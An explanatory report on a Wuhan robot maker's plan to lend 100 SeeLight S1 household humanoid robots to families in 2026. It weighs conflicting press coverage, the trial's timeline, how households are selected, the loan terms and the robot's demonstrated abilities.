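# The plan to place 100 humanoid robots in Chinese households

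## What is the plan, and who is behind it?

In June 2026, a robot maker in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, announced that it would place 100 humanoid robots in ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter. The robot, the SeeLight S1, has two arms and a wheeled base. The Chinese company GigaAI developed it for housework such as heating food, washing dishes and folding clothes, and unveiled it in Wuhan on 20 May.

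China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported the announcement in English on 8 June and noted that full details of the programme were still to come. The 100 free places would go to homes with elderly people, children or pets, according to Wu Yili (武一力, 2026) in *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*, written for the state-run China News Service. This family trial is separate from the first batch of 100 robots, which GigaAI assigned to housing for technology workers in Wuhan's Optics Valley district. News reports often confuse the two.

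### The companies and the people

Huang Guan founded GigaAI (极佳视界, Jijia Shijie) in 2023 and is its chief executive. He previously headed visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. The Standard's *Embodied AI startup GigaAI plans Hong Kong IPO at US3b valuation* places the company in Beijing. In September 2026 GigaAI became a joint-stock company with "Beijing" in its registered name, as Ke Yang (可杨, 2026) reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO*.

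GigaAI added home robots to its business recently. It also builds driving simulators and says it serves more than 30 carmakers and self-driving companies. It calls its factory robots Maker and uses the sub-brand SeeLight for its home robots. Most of this comes from a Zhidongxi (智东西) article, *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), which closely follows the company's own funding announcement and has the same enthusiastic tone.

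The relationship between GigaAI and Hubei Giga World Robot Co, the Wuhan firm that made the June announcement, is not entirely clear. China Daily's article does not mention GigaAI. It attributes the SeeLight S1 to the Wuhan firm and introduces Zhu Zheng as that firm's co-founder and chief scientist. A day earlier, Shen and Du (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that GigaAI developed the same robot, and they introduced Zhu as co-founder, chief scientist and chief executive of the SeeLight brand. Because the two companies share a robot and a chief scientist, the Wuhan firm looks like GigaAI's local arm. But neither article names the Wuhan firm's shareholders or says when it was founded, so it could be a wholly owned subsidiary or a venture with some local investment. If a source gives a founding year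 later than 2023 for "the company", it must mean the Wuhan firm, if the year is correct at all. The difference could matter to a household, since the firm that announced the plan may also be the one responsible for the robot.

Zhu has made most of the public comments about the trial. The other named spokesman is Ye Yun, partner and vice-president for research and development at the Wuhan firm, who explained to China Daily how the robot works and what data it will collect.

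GigaAI developed the robot with two partners, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance, according to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots*. The provincial government and Communist Party committee created the centre. It opened on 4 June 2025 and that September set up a company to run it commercially, according to *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026) in the overseas edition of the People's Daily (人民日报海外版). The centre has a showroom and a 3,100-square-metre training ground, where human trainers train more than a hundred robots in full-size mock-ups of shops, restaurants, workplaces and homes. The alliance represents the local industry, which the province backs with a 10-billion-yuan investment fund.

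In China Daily's article, Huang Quanzhou, who runs the centre's operations, describes the trial as a key step out of the laboratory and the factory. His centre helped develop the robot, so he is endorsing the trial as a partner, not as an outside expert.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Foreign reports have confused several of these facts. Kowal's *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów* (2026), on the Polish site Chip, attributes the SeeLight S1 to AgiBot and cites the Global Times article, which names only GigaAI. AgiBot is a separate company in Shanghai that also makes two-armed robots on wheels. It sold nearly 100 of them to a car-parts factory in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). These similarities may have caused the error. A second eWeek article, *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into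 Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026), calls GigaAI a Wuhan company.

When the South African technology site Stuff looked for the SeeLight S1's specifications, it found several companies called GigaAI, most of them unrelated to this one. At the time, the right company's website listed only the Maker H01, which looks extremely similar to the S1. The H01 is the factory model, and GigaAI put it to work in a tooling plant of the carmaker FAW in April 2026. Figures for the H01 don't show what the household robot can do.

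Names add to the confusion. SeeLight in Chinese is 拾光 (Shiguang), and the robot responds to "Xiaoguang". All three refer to the same machine.

### "Humanoid", "general-purpose" and "China's first"

The SeeLight S1 is 1.67 metres tall, with a wheeled base instead of legs and grippers instead of hands. People call it a humanoid because the Chinese industry uses the word for machines with two arms and a roughly human upper body, whether or not they have legs. This usage is ordinary in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Humanoid Robot 7S Store in Hubei Province Generating Buzz* (2026) describes a hospital guide called Yuanyou as a humanoid robot with wheels beneath its feet. GigaAI's own usage is inconsistent. Zhidongxi's article lists the S1 as a "wheeled-arm robot" when describing the company's hardware and as a "general-purpose humanoid" when promoting the product. In August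 the company launched a humanoid in the stricter sense, the two-legged Maker L01, as the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) reported in *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026).

"General-purpose" is a design goal for now, and it refers to how the robot works rather than how many tasks it can do. According to tech360.tv, many industrial robots run routines that an engineer has set up in advance, whereas GigaAI designed the S1 to interpret a request and plan its own movements. Zhu likewise told the Global Times that the robot "is not completing pre-written scripts". When Wu visited in June, the robot could complete seven household subtasks on its own, and the team was still teaching it others, such as feeding goldfish and arranging flowers.

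The claim that the S1 is China's first general-purpose robot for the home comes from GigaAI. eWeek attributes it to the company, Wu states it as fact without giving a source, and Shen and Du repeat it, citing Wu's agency. None of these publications has confirmed it. In May and June the claim covered only China, but by 15 June Zhidongxi's article was calling the S1 the world's first general-purpose humanoid to enter real homes. That is a much stronger claim because it also covers every foreign home pilot (any programme that puts a robot in lived-in homes before general sale). In August, the promotional piece *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), on the portal Jinri Redian (今日热点网), called SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes.

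Shen and Du's article gives some reason to doubt that the S1 was the first of its kind. It mentions media reports about people in China who had already tried housekeeping services by robots, but doesn't name the robots or the firms. If those services took place in people's homes, the S1 was not the first robot to do chores there. GigaAI could reply that the earlier machines were not general-purpose, or not humanoid, and these terms are so loose that the reply would be hard to refute. It may well be true that no Chinese company had previously launched a robot under the label "general-purpose household humanoid", but that is a narrower and much less interesting claim.

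### How such a robot learns

GigaAI's software, GigaBrain-0, is a vision-language-action model, which turns images from the robot's cameras and an instruction in words into movements. To heat chicken wings, for example, the robot has to find the food, grasp it, open the microwave, put the food in, close the door, wait and take the food out. Wu counts more than ten steps in heating food, each of which took over a thousand rounds of training. The model has learnt from many examples which movements tend to follow from which images and instructions, so nobody writes out the arm's exact path for a particular kitchen.

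A world model, by contrast, predicts how a scene changes. Palazzolo and Hornstein, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*, define world models as foundation models (large, broadly trained AI models) that approximate the physics of how people and objects interact with their surroundings. Given a picture of a table and a planned push of the robot's arm, such a model generates what the camera would see next, such as a cup sliding or tipping over. Developers can use the output as artificial training material or have the robot use it to evaluate a movement before making it. GigaAI uses a model called GigaWorld-0 to generate training material. Among investors, the company is best known for its world models.

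Training also needs examples from physical robots, known as real-robot data. Many come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. In the innovation centre's mock supermarket, the People's Daily reporter watched a trainer stand behind a robot and use hand controllers to make it pick an item off a shelf and drop it into a basket. Cameras on the robot's wrists recorded the view, and the system logged the path of each joint. Nearby, two other trainers in virtual-reality headsets swept and tidied shelves themselves while the equipment captured their movements. Engineers must still convert this human data for a robot's body.

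Real-robot data is slow to make, and the centre's output is unclear. The centre reported 24,000 usable records a day in June. In February its chief operating officer had told the Chinese Academy of Sciences' writer that it could collect over 1 million a year, which would take only six weeks at 24,000 a day. Either production jumped in the spring or the two figures measure different things.

A teleoperated robot can also look just like one that acts by itself on video, so a clip of a robot doing chores proves little about its autonomy until the maker says whether a person was controlling it.

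### Why homes are harder than factories or stages

Chinese humanoids have danced and turned somersaults in public for years, but Zhu told the Global Times that household tasks, such as warming chicken, require different abilities. Dancing and flips, he said, depend mainly on a robot's "cerebellum", named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. Developers can train these skills in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries a movement many times and uses a score to identify the better attempts. A flip involves the robot's own body and a flat floor, and the routine is the same at each performance. Household robots, Zhu said, depend on the "brain" because they have to make sense of their surroundings, plan, act and continue learning in rooms that keep changing.

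This argument has some merit, though it also suits a company that sells the "brain". Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains the difficulty with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Playing Go or solving mathematical problems can be easier for an AI system than picking things up or folding clothes. On this view, Zhu's division is too neat. Robots are bad at gripping a mug even though it takes almost no planning. The task requires touch, sight and fine control of force, which sound more like the cerebellum's work. The users whom Shen and Du mention waited more than ten minutes for a robot to fold one garment, and saw a robot spill water when it reached for a mug. Li thinks robots are weak in both areas, since they also struggle with judgment and reasoning.

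Simulation can teach robots many skills cheaply but is a poor substitute for physical feedback, especially with soft objects, according to a second report in the People's Daily overseas edition (人民日报海外版), *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026). It therefore helps less with household tasks, such as handling towels that fall differently each time, than with dancing.

Factories avoid much of this because their owners can arrange them around the machine. Huang Quanzhou contrasts their fixed workflows with homes, where layouts differ, tasks are fragmented and there are always obstacles. At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, the People's Daily reporter found that the crowd kept a robot dog from properly demonstrating how it finds lost objects. Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied-intelligence centre at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, sees the main difficulty as completing tasks safely and reliably, again and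 again, in a changing home, rather than performing any single action.

Some of GigaAI's competitors think robots should enter homes last. Huang Qingqiu, chief technology officer of the start-up 墨奇智能, argued at Wuzhen that developers should first develop their robots' skills in hotels and serviced apartments, which are complex, busy places that provide plenty of data. GigaAI chose to start with housing, but by August it was also planning to test robots in the malls of the furniture chain Red Star Macalline, which its publicity described as a transfer station on the way to the home.

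## Which 100 robots are meant, and have they arrived?

The employee-housing phase and the family trial have separate timetables. In May, GigaAI planned to put the first 100 robots into workers' housing by the end of the month, and it later scheduled the family trial for the third quarter of 2026. China News Service reported on 6 June that the first 100 robots had moved in, but no reporter seems to have counted them or watched one work in an occupied flat. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any family has received a robot through the trial.

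### The May plan

Five days after the 20 May launch, eWeek set out GigaAI's schedule, drawing partly on the South China Morning Post. The company would place 100 robots in "employee housing linked to high-tech industrial zones" before the end of the month, and free trials in Wuhan homes would follow in the first half of 2027. Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China* gave the same two steps and dates, citing Fast Company. Both sites drew on other outlets, which may have used the same Chinese report, so their agreement is weak evidence that the schedule is correct.

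Reports differ on whose homes these were. eWeek's wording suggests flats for people who work at many different firms in the district. Humanoid.guide wrote of "employees' homes" and called the phase internal testing, which suggests that GigaAI's own staff would take the robots home. A company text from August supports eWeek's version, since it places the robots in 光谷之寓 (roughly "Optics Valley Apartments") and calls the site a real residential community. The company hasn't said who the tenants are, and some could still work for GigaAI or its partners.

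Two weaker sources suggest that the public could try the robot much sooner than 2027. According to *Wuhan debuts Shiguang S1 home humanoid robot* (2026), a short item in a personal news digest, the company had launched a "test-drive program" for Wuhan families by 25 May but had not announced how many robots it would involve. traeai's *GigaBrain*, a page of automated news summaries, has an entry for 28 May saying that the S1 would be open for 体验 ("experience") from 31 May. The word can mean anything from ten minutes in a showroom to a month's loan, and China News Service also used it in its June headline. These early notices may refer only to visitors trying the robot in a show flat, which would fit with a 2027 date for the free trials.

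### A new date in June

The date changed within two weeks. Wu visited the robot on 5 June and reported that the team planned to open the 100 free places to applicants in the third quarter. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du much the same for their 7 June article, and China Daily reported the third-quarter start on 8 June. The change brought the family trial forward by at least three months, and possibly by almost a year.

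None of these reports explains the change or mentions the earlier date. GigaAI announced a funding round on 15 June and was considering a stock-market listing by July, so it had reasons to show quick progress. But nothing published connects either to the new schedule. The May reports may also have mistranslated the plan from Chinese.

Wu described what families would get as 名额, meaning places or slots. China Daily reported this as a plan to send 100 robots to households, and most foreign coverage repeated that version. But GigaAI could fill 100 places with 20 robots by moving each one through five homes, or it could reuse the machines from the employee-housing phase. Because either approach would mean there is no second hundred robots, it isn't safe to add the two groups together and count 200 machines.

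It isn't clear which model the families would receive, either. China Daily names the SeeLight S1, but Zhu told the Global Times that GigaAI would launch an improved robot, the SeeLight S2, in the same quarter, with a smaller base that suits compact kitchens and bathrooms. According to Wu, the targets for the next version are a base 60% smaller, a battery that lasts 70% longer and 40% more reach, enough to fetch things from 2.2 metres up. With the S2 almost ready, GigaAI might well prefer to lend that model to families in small flats.

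### What the press visit established

The June reports are based largely on one visit. On 5 June, Wu visited a 150-square-metre apartment in Optics Valley and watched an S1 prepare food. Shen and Du describe the same apartment secondhand, attributing their description to China News Service and using a photograph supplied by Zhu.

Shen and Du call the place a "model apartment", whereas Wu writes only "apartment" in the version reprinted on the Science and Technology Daily website. They also mention two robots working at once and report that the robots had learned the chores in less than a month of on-site training, which probably means that GigaAI trained them in the same rooms where the press later watched them. That is a sensible way to prepare a demonstration, but it means reporters couldn't see how an S1 copes with an unfamiliar kitchen.

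Wu's claim about the other robots is a single sentence: 首批百台机器人已进驻社区开启规模化测试, or "the first hundred robots have moved into the community and begun large-scale testing". Wu gives no source, doesn't name the community and doesn't describe seeing any of the other machines. 社区 means a residential community or neighbourhood, so the sentence would be true whether 100 tenants had robots in their kitchens or most of the robots were in vacant flats in the same complex, where engineers had yet to set them up.

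Zhu's remarks to the Global Times point towards the more modest reading. Zhu said trial programmes "will be opened to real households in the third quarter", which suggests that the company did not count whatever was happening in early June as a trial in real households. But Zhu may have meant families as opposed to single workers in staff housing, and the workers' flats may already have been in use. The published reports don't settle this.

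Model apartments, staff housing and family homes test the robots in very different ways. In a model apartment, the company picks the furniture and can retrain the robot whenever it fails, and nobody needs the kitchen for anything else. If the robots in staff housing are in occupied flats, they have to work around tenants' belongings and habits. But flats in one complex probably share a few floor plans, and an engineer can reach any of them quickly. A family's home may be anywhere in the city, and its furniture wasn't chosen with a robot in mind. The family trial is also aimed at homes with elderly people, children or pets, who are the most likely to get in the robot's way and the most vulnerable if something goes wrong.

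### How the headlines got ahead

The coverage blurred these distinctions almost immediately. Shen and Du's headline describes the robot as undergoing "real-home trials", although their first sentence places it in a model apartment. In the text, Wu's phrase "moved into the community" became "entered household testing".

On the same day, eWeek ran the headline "China's GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial". The article describes "model homes" and "a demonstration apartment in Wuhan", and the only robots it shows at work are the two from the press visit. It cites the Global Times and China Daily, but China Daily's 8 June article describes a plan that had not yet started. Two weeks earlier, the same eWeek writer had correctly distinguished employee housing from the later family trials. The June article omits this distinction, so a reader would naturally assume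 that 100 ordinary families already had robots.

Kowal went a little further on 9 June, writing that a programme of household tests had begun. Humanoid.guide had made a similar mistake in May, when it wrote in a headline that the S1 "begins" its home deployment but in the text that it "will begin". Stuff was more careful, writing on 15 June only that GigaAI was "reportedly" sending robots into homes.

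The misreporting probably came more from haste than from any wish to mislead. Hardly anyone outside Wuhan had direct access to the robot, so each outlet rewrote the previous one's account, and "homes" became shorthand for a model apartment and some staff housing.

### Who ordered 100 robots?

A third use of the number appeared in material for investors. Zhidongxi's article of 15 June, which accompanied the funding round, said that the S1 had won China's first order for 100 units in "real household settings" and that operation at scale would begin in the third quarter. traeai's summary shows the claim was already circulating on 28 May. Neither page names the buyer or gives a price or delivery date.

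The order is unlikely to be the family trial. Places in that trial are free, and a company doesn't normally describe its own loans as an order unless a third party has agreed to pay for the machines. The employee-housing phase is a much better match. It has the same number of robots and the same timing, and traeai's summary describes deploying 100 robots in real households to gather data over a long period. If the match is right, the most likely buyer is whoever runs or finances the workers' apartments, though no published source confirms this inference. *機器人公司極佳視界擬今年內來港上市* (2026), a July article in the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報), lists the carmaker China FAW, the retailer JD.com and the courier EMS as customers, based on GigaAI's website. None of them is known for housing, but the newspaper's list may be only a selection.

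The order's value as evidence of demand depends on who the buyer is. A hundred households each deciding to pay for an S1 would be a strong sign of demand, but a single order from a housing operator, perhaps one with links to the local government that supports the industry, would show only that one institution was willing to host or fund an experiment. The word "order" may also be misleading if little money changed hands.

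The third-quarter date for operation at scale also seems to conflict with Wu's report, nine days earlier, that large-scale testing was already under way. The company may count testing and operation as separate stages, or only some of the robots may have arrived by June.

An unrelated delivery gives a small reason to suspect the latter. Yicai (第一财经) reported in *华中地区最大规模机器人在光谷集中交付* (2026) that the Wuhan company 诚芯智联 held a handover on 6 August at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, GigaAI's partner. The delivery covered nearly 100 patrol robots, and the company handed over 30 of them, all four-legged, that day. They are easy to confuse with the SeeLight S1 robots because the number, district and venue are similar. Xia Ke, a co-founder of the company, called the event the largest single delivery so far in central China's robot industry. If GigaAI had delivered 100 robots together in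 Optics Valley two months before, Xia would have been wrong. But Xia's claim is a company's boast about itself, and GigaAI could have installed its robots a few at a time.

### The position in December 2026

The most recent statement about the robots in workers' housing is the company text that Jinri Redian published on 25 August. It says the S1 entered the community at 光谷之寓 this year and has begun working in "real home settings". It doesn't give the number of robots or flats, or mention any tenants.

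Even the date of the August text is doubtful. The text is mainly about a "recent" visit by Zhu and the product chief Sun Shaoyan to the headquarters of the furniture chain Red Star Macalline. *红星美凯龙×国内首个世界模型“独角兽”极佳视界* (2026), an earlier notice on the same portal, dates what looks like the same visit, with the same visitors and host, to 24 June. The August text may therefore have been written in June and published late, in which case it isn't evidence that any robots were still working at the end of the summer.

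The third quarter ended on 30 September. There appear to be no Chinese or English news reports since 1 September of applications opening, a first family receiving a robot or the release of the SeeLight S2. There also seem to be none about the "founder's edition" for real households, which GigaAI had promised to open for reservations when it launched the S2. The last event a reporter witnessed was the demonstration on 5 June.

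A delay is the most likely explanation for the lack of press reports. GigaAI's official WeChat account received more than 2,000 messages from would-be participants in June, according to China Daily, and the company could have chosen families from among them without telling the press. But that would be out of character, since GigaAI publicised its plan widely, launched a two-legged robot in August and became a joint-stock company in September. The first family to live with an S1 would also make an excellent story for the company and for the state media that covered the announcement.

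The S2 may be part of the reason. If GigaAI decided that the S1's base was too big for ordinary flats, it would have to wait for the new model before starting the family trial. This is speculation, since the company hasn't announced a delay.

The People's Daily overseas edition published a long article on 16 November about when robots will enter the home, and it doesn't mention GigaAI or the Wuhan trial. The omission is weak evidence, because the reporter mainly covered exhibitors at the Wuzhen fair. Still, the article includes an American company's experiment in 30 home environments, which was not part of the fair, and 100 robots in Chinese homes would have been at least as relevant.

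If the free trials start before July 2027, GigaAI will have met the schedule it gave at the launch in May, though it will have missed the dates it gave in June. Huang Guan said in July that the company might list in Hong Kong as early as this year. A prospectus there normally includes audited accounts and information about the largest customers, so it might show whether anyone paid for the 100 robots, and perhaps how many the company has delivered.

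## How are households chosen, and on what terms?

The free places are meant for Wuhan homes with elderly people, children or pets, but GigaAI has said little else about how it will choose families or what terms they must accept. According to China Daily, Zhu Zheng's selection principle is "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures". As of June, the company had not said how long families could keep the robot or who would pay if it broke something, and no application form or contract seems to have become public since.

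### The selection rule

The June reports differ on who can apply. In Wu's report, applicants seem to need an elderly person, a child or a pet at home. Shen and Du quote Zhu as saying that the trials would open to real households "including" those with elderly residents and children, which leaves room for others, such as a young couple without children or pets. China Daily gives only the general principle and doesn't limit places in the trials to Wuhan households. Zhu's wording is probably closer to what the company intends, since a group with no childless couples and no young people living alone would hardly cover diverse family structures.

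The interest in households with old people, children and pets makes sense for product development. Shang Dengke, the robot's project manager, told Wu that the robot would learn to read picture books, keep people company and clean up after pets, because demand for such help was growing. To teach it these skills, the company needs homes where people want that help. The drawback for families is that the company may choose them because they need help with jobs the robot can't do yet.

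Zhu's principle also has two aims, to reflect real-life households and to cover diverse structures, which conflict in a group of only 100. The company would meet the first by picking each kind of home roughly in proportion to its share of the city, and the second by reserving places for unusual ones. If one household in fifty consisted of a grandparent raising a grandchild, a proportional group would include two such homes, too few to learn much from. A group built for variety might include ten, but would be less representative of Wuhan. Either approach is defensible, and the company hasn't said which it prefers.

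GigaAI has not said who will choose the households. It will probably do so itself, perhaps with the innovation centre that helped develop the robot. If it can choose freely, it has a reason to favour homes where the robot will do well, such as large, tidy flats near its engineers. It could avoid this by grouping applicants by type and drawing lots within each group. Nothing published suggests that it plans to do this or has ruled it out.

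The categories are also broad. "Children" could mean a crawling baby or a teenager, and "elderly people" could mean an active 65-year-old or someone with dementia who is unsteady on their feet. In its August text on Jinri Redian, the company lists the safety of old people and children among the reasons the home is one of the hardest places for a robot to work. It would be sensible to keep the first robots away from babies and very frail people, even though some of their families have the most to gain. But the company has not published any such exclusion or a promise to inspect a home before delivering a robot.

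### The people who wrote in

About 2,000 people had messaged the company by early June, although applications hadn't opened. China Daily describes three of the inquiries. One came from a working woman who was exhausted from looking after two children and her elderly parents and wanted more time with the children. Another came from a couple, both 75, who lived without help and struggled with cooking and cleaning. They hoped the robot would do the chores, remind them to take their medication and chat with them. The third came from someone whose two dogs and two cats constantly left the home in a mess, and who wondered whether a robot would be any real use.

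These examples include children, old age and pets, and match the programme's target groups so closely that the company or the reporters probably chose them for that reason. So they show how much people expect, but not how common each kind of request was. The chores the robot could do by itself in June would help the couple with part of their housework but not with their medication.

The WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages for 100 places, so if each came from a different eligible household, the average sender would have at most a one in twenty chance of getting a robot. But the messages weren't applications, and the senders hadn't seen any terms. Some may lose interest once they learn what the robot will record. Others may have written more than once or live outside Wuhan, since anyone in China can message the account. If only half the messages came from eligible Wuhan homes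 and nobody else applied, the odds would improve to about one in ten. If the publicity brought in 10,000 applicants, they would fall to one in a hundred.

Families would also have different odds of being chosen. A company that wants a variety of households might accept the only applicant of an unusual type and turn down hundreds of couples with one child.

The messages show that plenty of people would like a free robot. Wu also stopped residents at random, and they were less enthusiastic. Most cared about whether a home robot would be useful and worth the money, and one said it should improve people's lives rather than be a passing novelty. These street interviews are too few to represent opinion in Wuhan, but they are a useful contrast with the messages because the people interviewed had not gone looking for a robot.

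The volunteers probably differ from typical families in ways that quotas for age or pets wouldn't correct. They heard about the trial early and took the trouble to write, and they are presumably less worried than most people about having a machine with cameras in the kitchen. Many will be keen on technology and patient with its faults. Others, like the 75-year-old couple, may be desperate for help, and could be very forgiving or quickly disappointed. The company could recruit some families through neighbourhood committees or care services to reach people who don't follow robotics news, though this would take longer than choosing from those who have already written.

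### Will the robot fit?

The 150-square-metre apartment from the June press visit is large for a Chinese city, where many families live in flats little more than half that size. It had room for two robots to work at once, but in a small kitchen a single S1 might leave no room for the cook.

Wu says the robot's footprint is less than one square metre, which is too imprecise for a family to know whether it would fit. A square base just under that limit would be almost a metre wide, too wide for many interior doors, while a base half as wide would get through easily. None of the June reports gives the width. China Daily describes a promotional video in which the S1 cleans a bathroom, including the toilet, so it can get into at least one bathroom.

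The plan to make the base 60% smaller in the next version suggests that space is a problem. In Wu's report that figure refers to volume, so the width would shrink by less. If the engineers shrink the base equally in every direction, its width falls by about 26%, which would take a base 80 centimetres wide, for example, down to 59 centimetres. If they keep the height and shrink the length and width equally, the width falls by about 37%, to 51 centimetres. Either reduction could decide whether the robot gets past a fridge in a corridor.

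Better software can't get the robot through a door that is too narrow. Stairs are presumably out of the question for a machine on wheels, so it could serve only one floor of a two-storey flat, and in an old building without a lift, someone would have to carry it up. According to Wu, the S1 can at least map a new home in three dimensions by itself, and if someone moves the furniture, a spoken command makes it learn the layout again within minutes, without a visit from an engineer.

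The company's text on Jinri Redian mentions floor width and the height of door openings, which vary between homes, among the difficulties. The company has not published a minimum floor area or door width for the family trial.

Any size limit would affect who gets a place. If the company accepts only large flats, the families will tend to be richer than average, and the couple of 75, whose home is older and smaller, may lose out. If it accepts everyone, some robots will stay in the living room throughout the trial. Huang Quanzhou of the innovation centre told China Daily that humanoids would become more common in high-end residential communities and elderly care institutions within one to three years, and would increasingly enter ordinary homes over five years and beyond. His forecast is about sales, but it puts ordinary homes later, which is somewhat at odds with the trial's promise to start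 with ordinary families.

### The terms of the loan

The Chinese government has set conditions for a similar pilot. In May 2025 the industry and civil affairs ministries issued *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, a notice inviting companies to test eldercare robots in homes, neighbourhoods and institutions. The household tasks it lists include washing dishes, cleaning, putting away clothes and airing bedding. GigaAI wants the S1 to do much of the same work.

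| | Family trial, as announced in June 2026 | Home pilots under the ministries' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No information | Testing period of at least six months |
| Scale | 100 places | At least 200 households and 200 robots |
| Price | Free | No rule |
| Support | Guidance on use and feedback channels | Safety staff, with regular training |
| Data | Collection with the user's informed consent | Design must take account of privacy risks |
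| Accidents | No information | Prompt reports on causes and remedies |
| Progress reports | No information | Every two months, kept on file |
| Repairs and damage | No information | No rule |
| Leaving early | No information | No rule |
| End of the loan, option to buy | No information | No rule |

The ministries' conditions apply to companies that joined their programme, for which provincial authorities had to submit candidates by 10 July 2025. None of the June reports mentions GigaAI being a member, and 100 homes would be too few to meet the programme's minimum. The notice is still a fair standard for comparison, because it shows what officials already thought a serious home test required when GigaAI announced its own a year later. However, it sets out companies' obligations to the ministries and hardly mentions any to the families, so even full compliance would leave the last three rows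 of the table blank.

The length of the loan matters most to a family. A week would be little more than a long demonstration, but after six months people might have reorganised their housework around the robot. China Daily quotes Ye Yun as saying that the robot keeps learning through daily use and gets smarter over time. If so, a short trial would end just as the robot was becoming useful, and a long one would make it harder to give back. The 75-year-old couple might have to arrange other help at short notice if they lost it.

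geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* has a headline that could make the scheme sound like a giveaway. But Wu's report specifies that the places are for trial use (试用), so families should expect to return the robot. Nobody has said whether they could buy it afterwards, or at what price.

Huang told China Daily that the trial would help "explore a commercial model covering maintenance and after-sales services". This probably means that the company will maintain the robots and find out what that costs. But under a commercial model customers eventually pay, so a careful applicant would want it in writing that families in the trial won't pay for repairs or for damage the robot causes, such as a broken bowl or a flooded kitchen floor. Chinese law may give the family a claim for such damage whatever the contract provides, but a clear clause would save them from having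 to argue about it.

The right to leave early is simpler, and the company would have little excuse for omitting it. A family may find the robot slow, frightening or in the way, and a grandparent who moves in halfway through won't have agreed to the trial. The company would lose very little by promising to collect the robot on request, since it has a long list of people who want one.

A contract would also have to say whether GigaAI or the Wuhan firm is responsible for the robot. A family with a complaint would need to know which, particularly if the Wuhan firm had few assets.

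The full details still pending in June don't seem to have appeared since, in the press or on the open web. The August text on Jinri Redian doesn't mention the family trial. A form would most likely be on the company's WeChat account, where the first 2,000 people wrote, and news sites could easily have missed a notice there.

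## What can the robot do in a home?

In a flat where GigaAI had trained it, the SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated chicken wings and put them on the table in under eight minutes. The company has not published success rates for the S1. Its tests of the Maker H01, a similar-looking robot, suggest that the robot usually succeeds at chores such as heating food and washing up after being trained for each task. Without that training, the H01 usually failed at complex tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

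### The hardware

Wu says the S1 charges in two hours and runs for eight. At the pace of the June demonstration, the robot could serve about 60 small meals on one charge, so the battery is unlikely to limit how much a family uses it. But Wu doesn't say whether the eight hours are continuous work or include long periods of standing still, when the motors need much less power.

The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, has a base of under one square metre and rolls almost silently. Its grippers open and close like tongs. They suit plates, sleeves and door handles, but make it harder to do jobs that people do with several fingers at once, such as peeling an egg.

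GigaAI's targets for its next model, the SeeLight S2, suggest where the S1 falls short. The team wants to shrink the base by 60% to suit small flats and extend battery life by 70%, from eight hours to nearly fourteen, so the robot could be on call from breakfast until late evening. A 40% longer reach would let it clean windows and fetch things from 2.2 metres up. If that percentage refers to height, the S1 can reach only about 1.57 metres, which is lower than its own head and too low for most of a kitchen wall cupboard.

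These targets are hard to combine. A smaller chassis leaves less room for batteries, which wheeled robots usually carry in the base. A narrower base also makes a robot more likely to tip over when it lifts a heavy pot down from 2.2 metres. GigaAI hasn't explained how the S2 will meet all these targets.

### How it learns the layout

The S1 maps where the furniture is in a new home so it can work out how to roll from the fridge to the table. If the family later moves the table, the robot may head for the table's old spot until someone tells it to "relearn the environment" (重新学习环境).

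The robot can't learn from the map how to use what it finds. The software that moves its arms may need new training before the robot can open a fridge with a recessed handle or use a microwave with a dial instead of buttons.

Ye Yun told China Daily that the robot adapts to rearranged furniture in real time, which seems to make the spoken command unnecessary. The two accounts could both be true if the cameras detect a chair in the way immediately but the stored map needs a new scan after bigger changes. Wu describes the command but doesn't mention trying it.

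### The video, the demonstration and the list of skills

The most impressive chores appear only in the company's own footage. China Daily describes a promotional video of the S1 doing a day of housework. The robot makes the bed, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk, loads the washing machine and cleans the toilet, then wipes its grippers with wet wipes. Later it hangs up and folds the laundry, straightens the sofa, feeds the fish and waters the plants. eWeek describes launch footage that also shows it chopping vegetables and opening curtains.

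Such footage doesn't show how many attempts the crew needed. The team was still teaching the robot to feed goldfish when Wu visited on 5 June. The goldfish scene in the video may have been an early success that the robot couldn't yet repeat reliably, or a person may have controlled the robot.

Reporters saw much less. Wu asked the robot to get some bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. Wu specified the food, the order and the appliance, so the robot had few decisions to make. Shen and Du quote a vaguer request: "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast." To do that, the robot would have to decide what to make or have already learnt a standard breakfast. Wu's wording is better evidence because Wu was in the room and Shen and Du were not, though the hosts may have demonstrated both.

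Shen and Du, citing China News Service, add that the breakfast robot cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher, and that a second S1 took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. The reprint of Wu's article doesn't describe any of this, so the evidence for the folding is secondhand. Neither article reports how many garments the robot folded, how long it took or whether it made mistakes.

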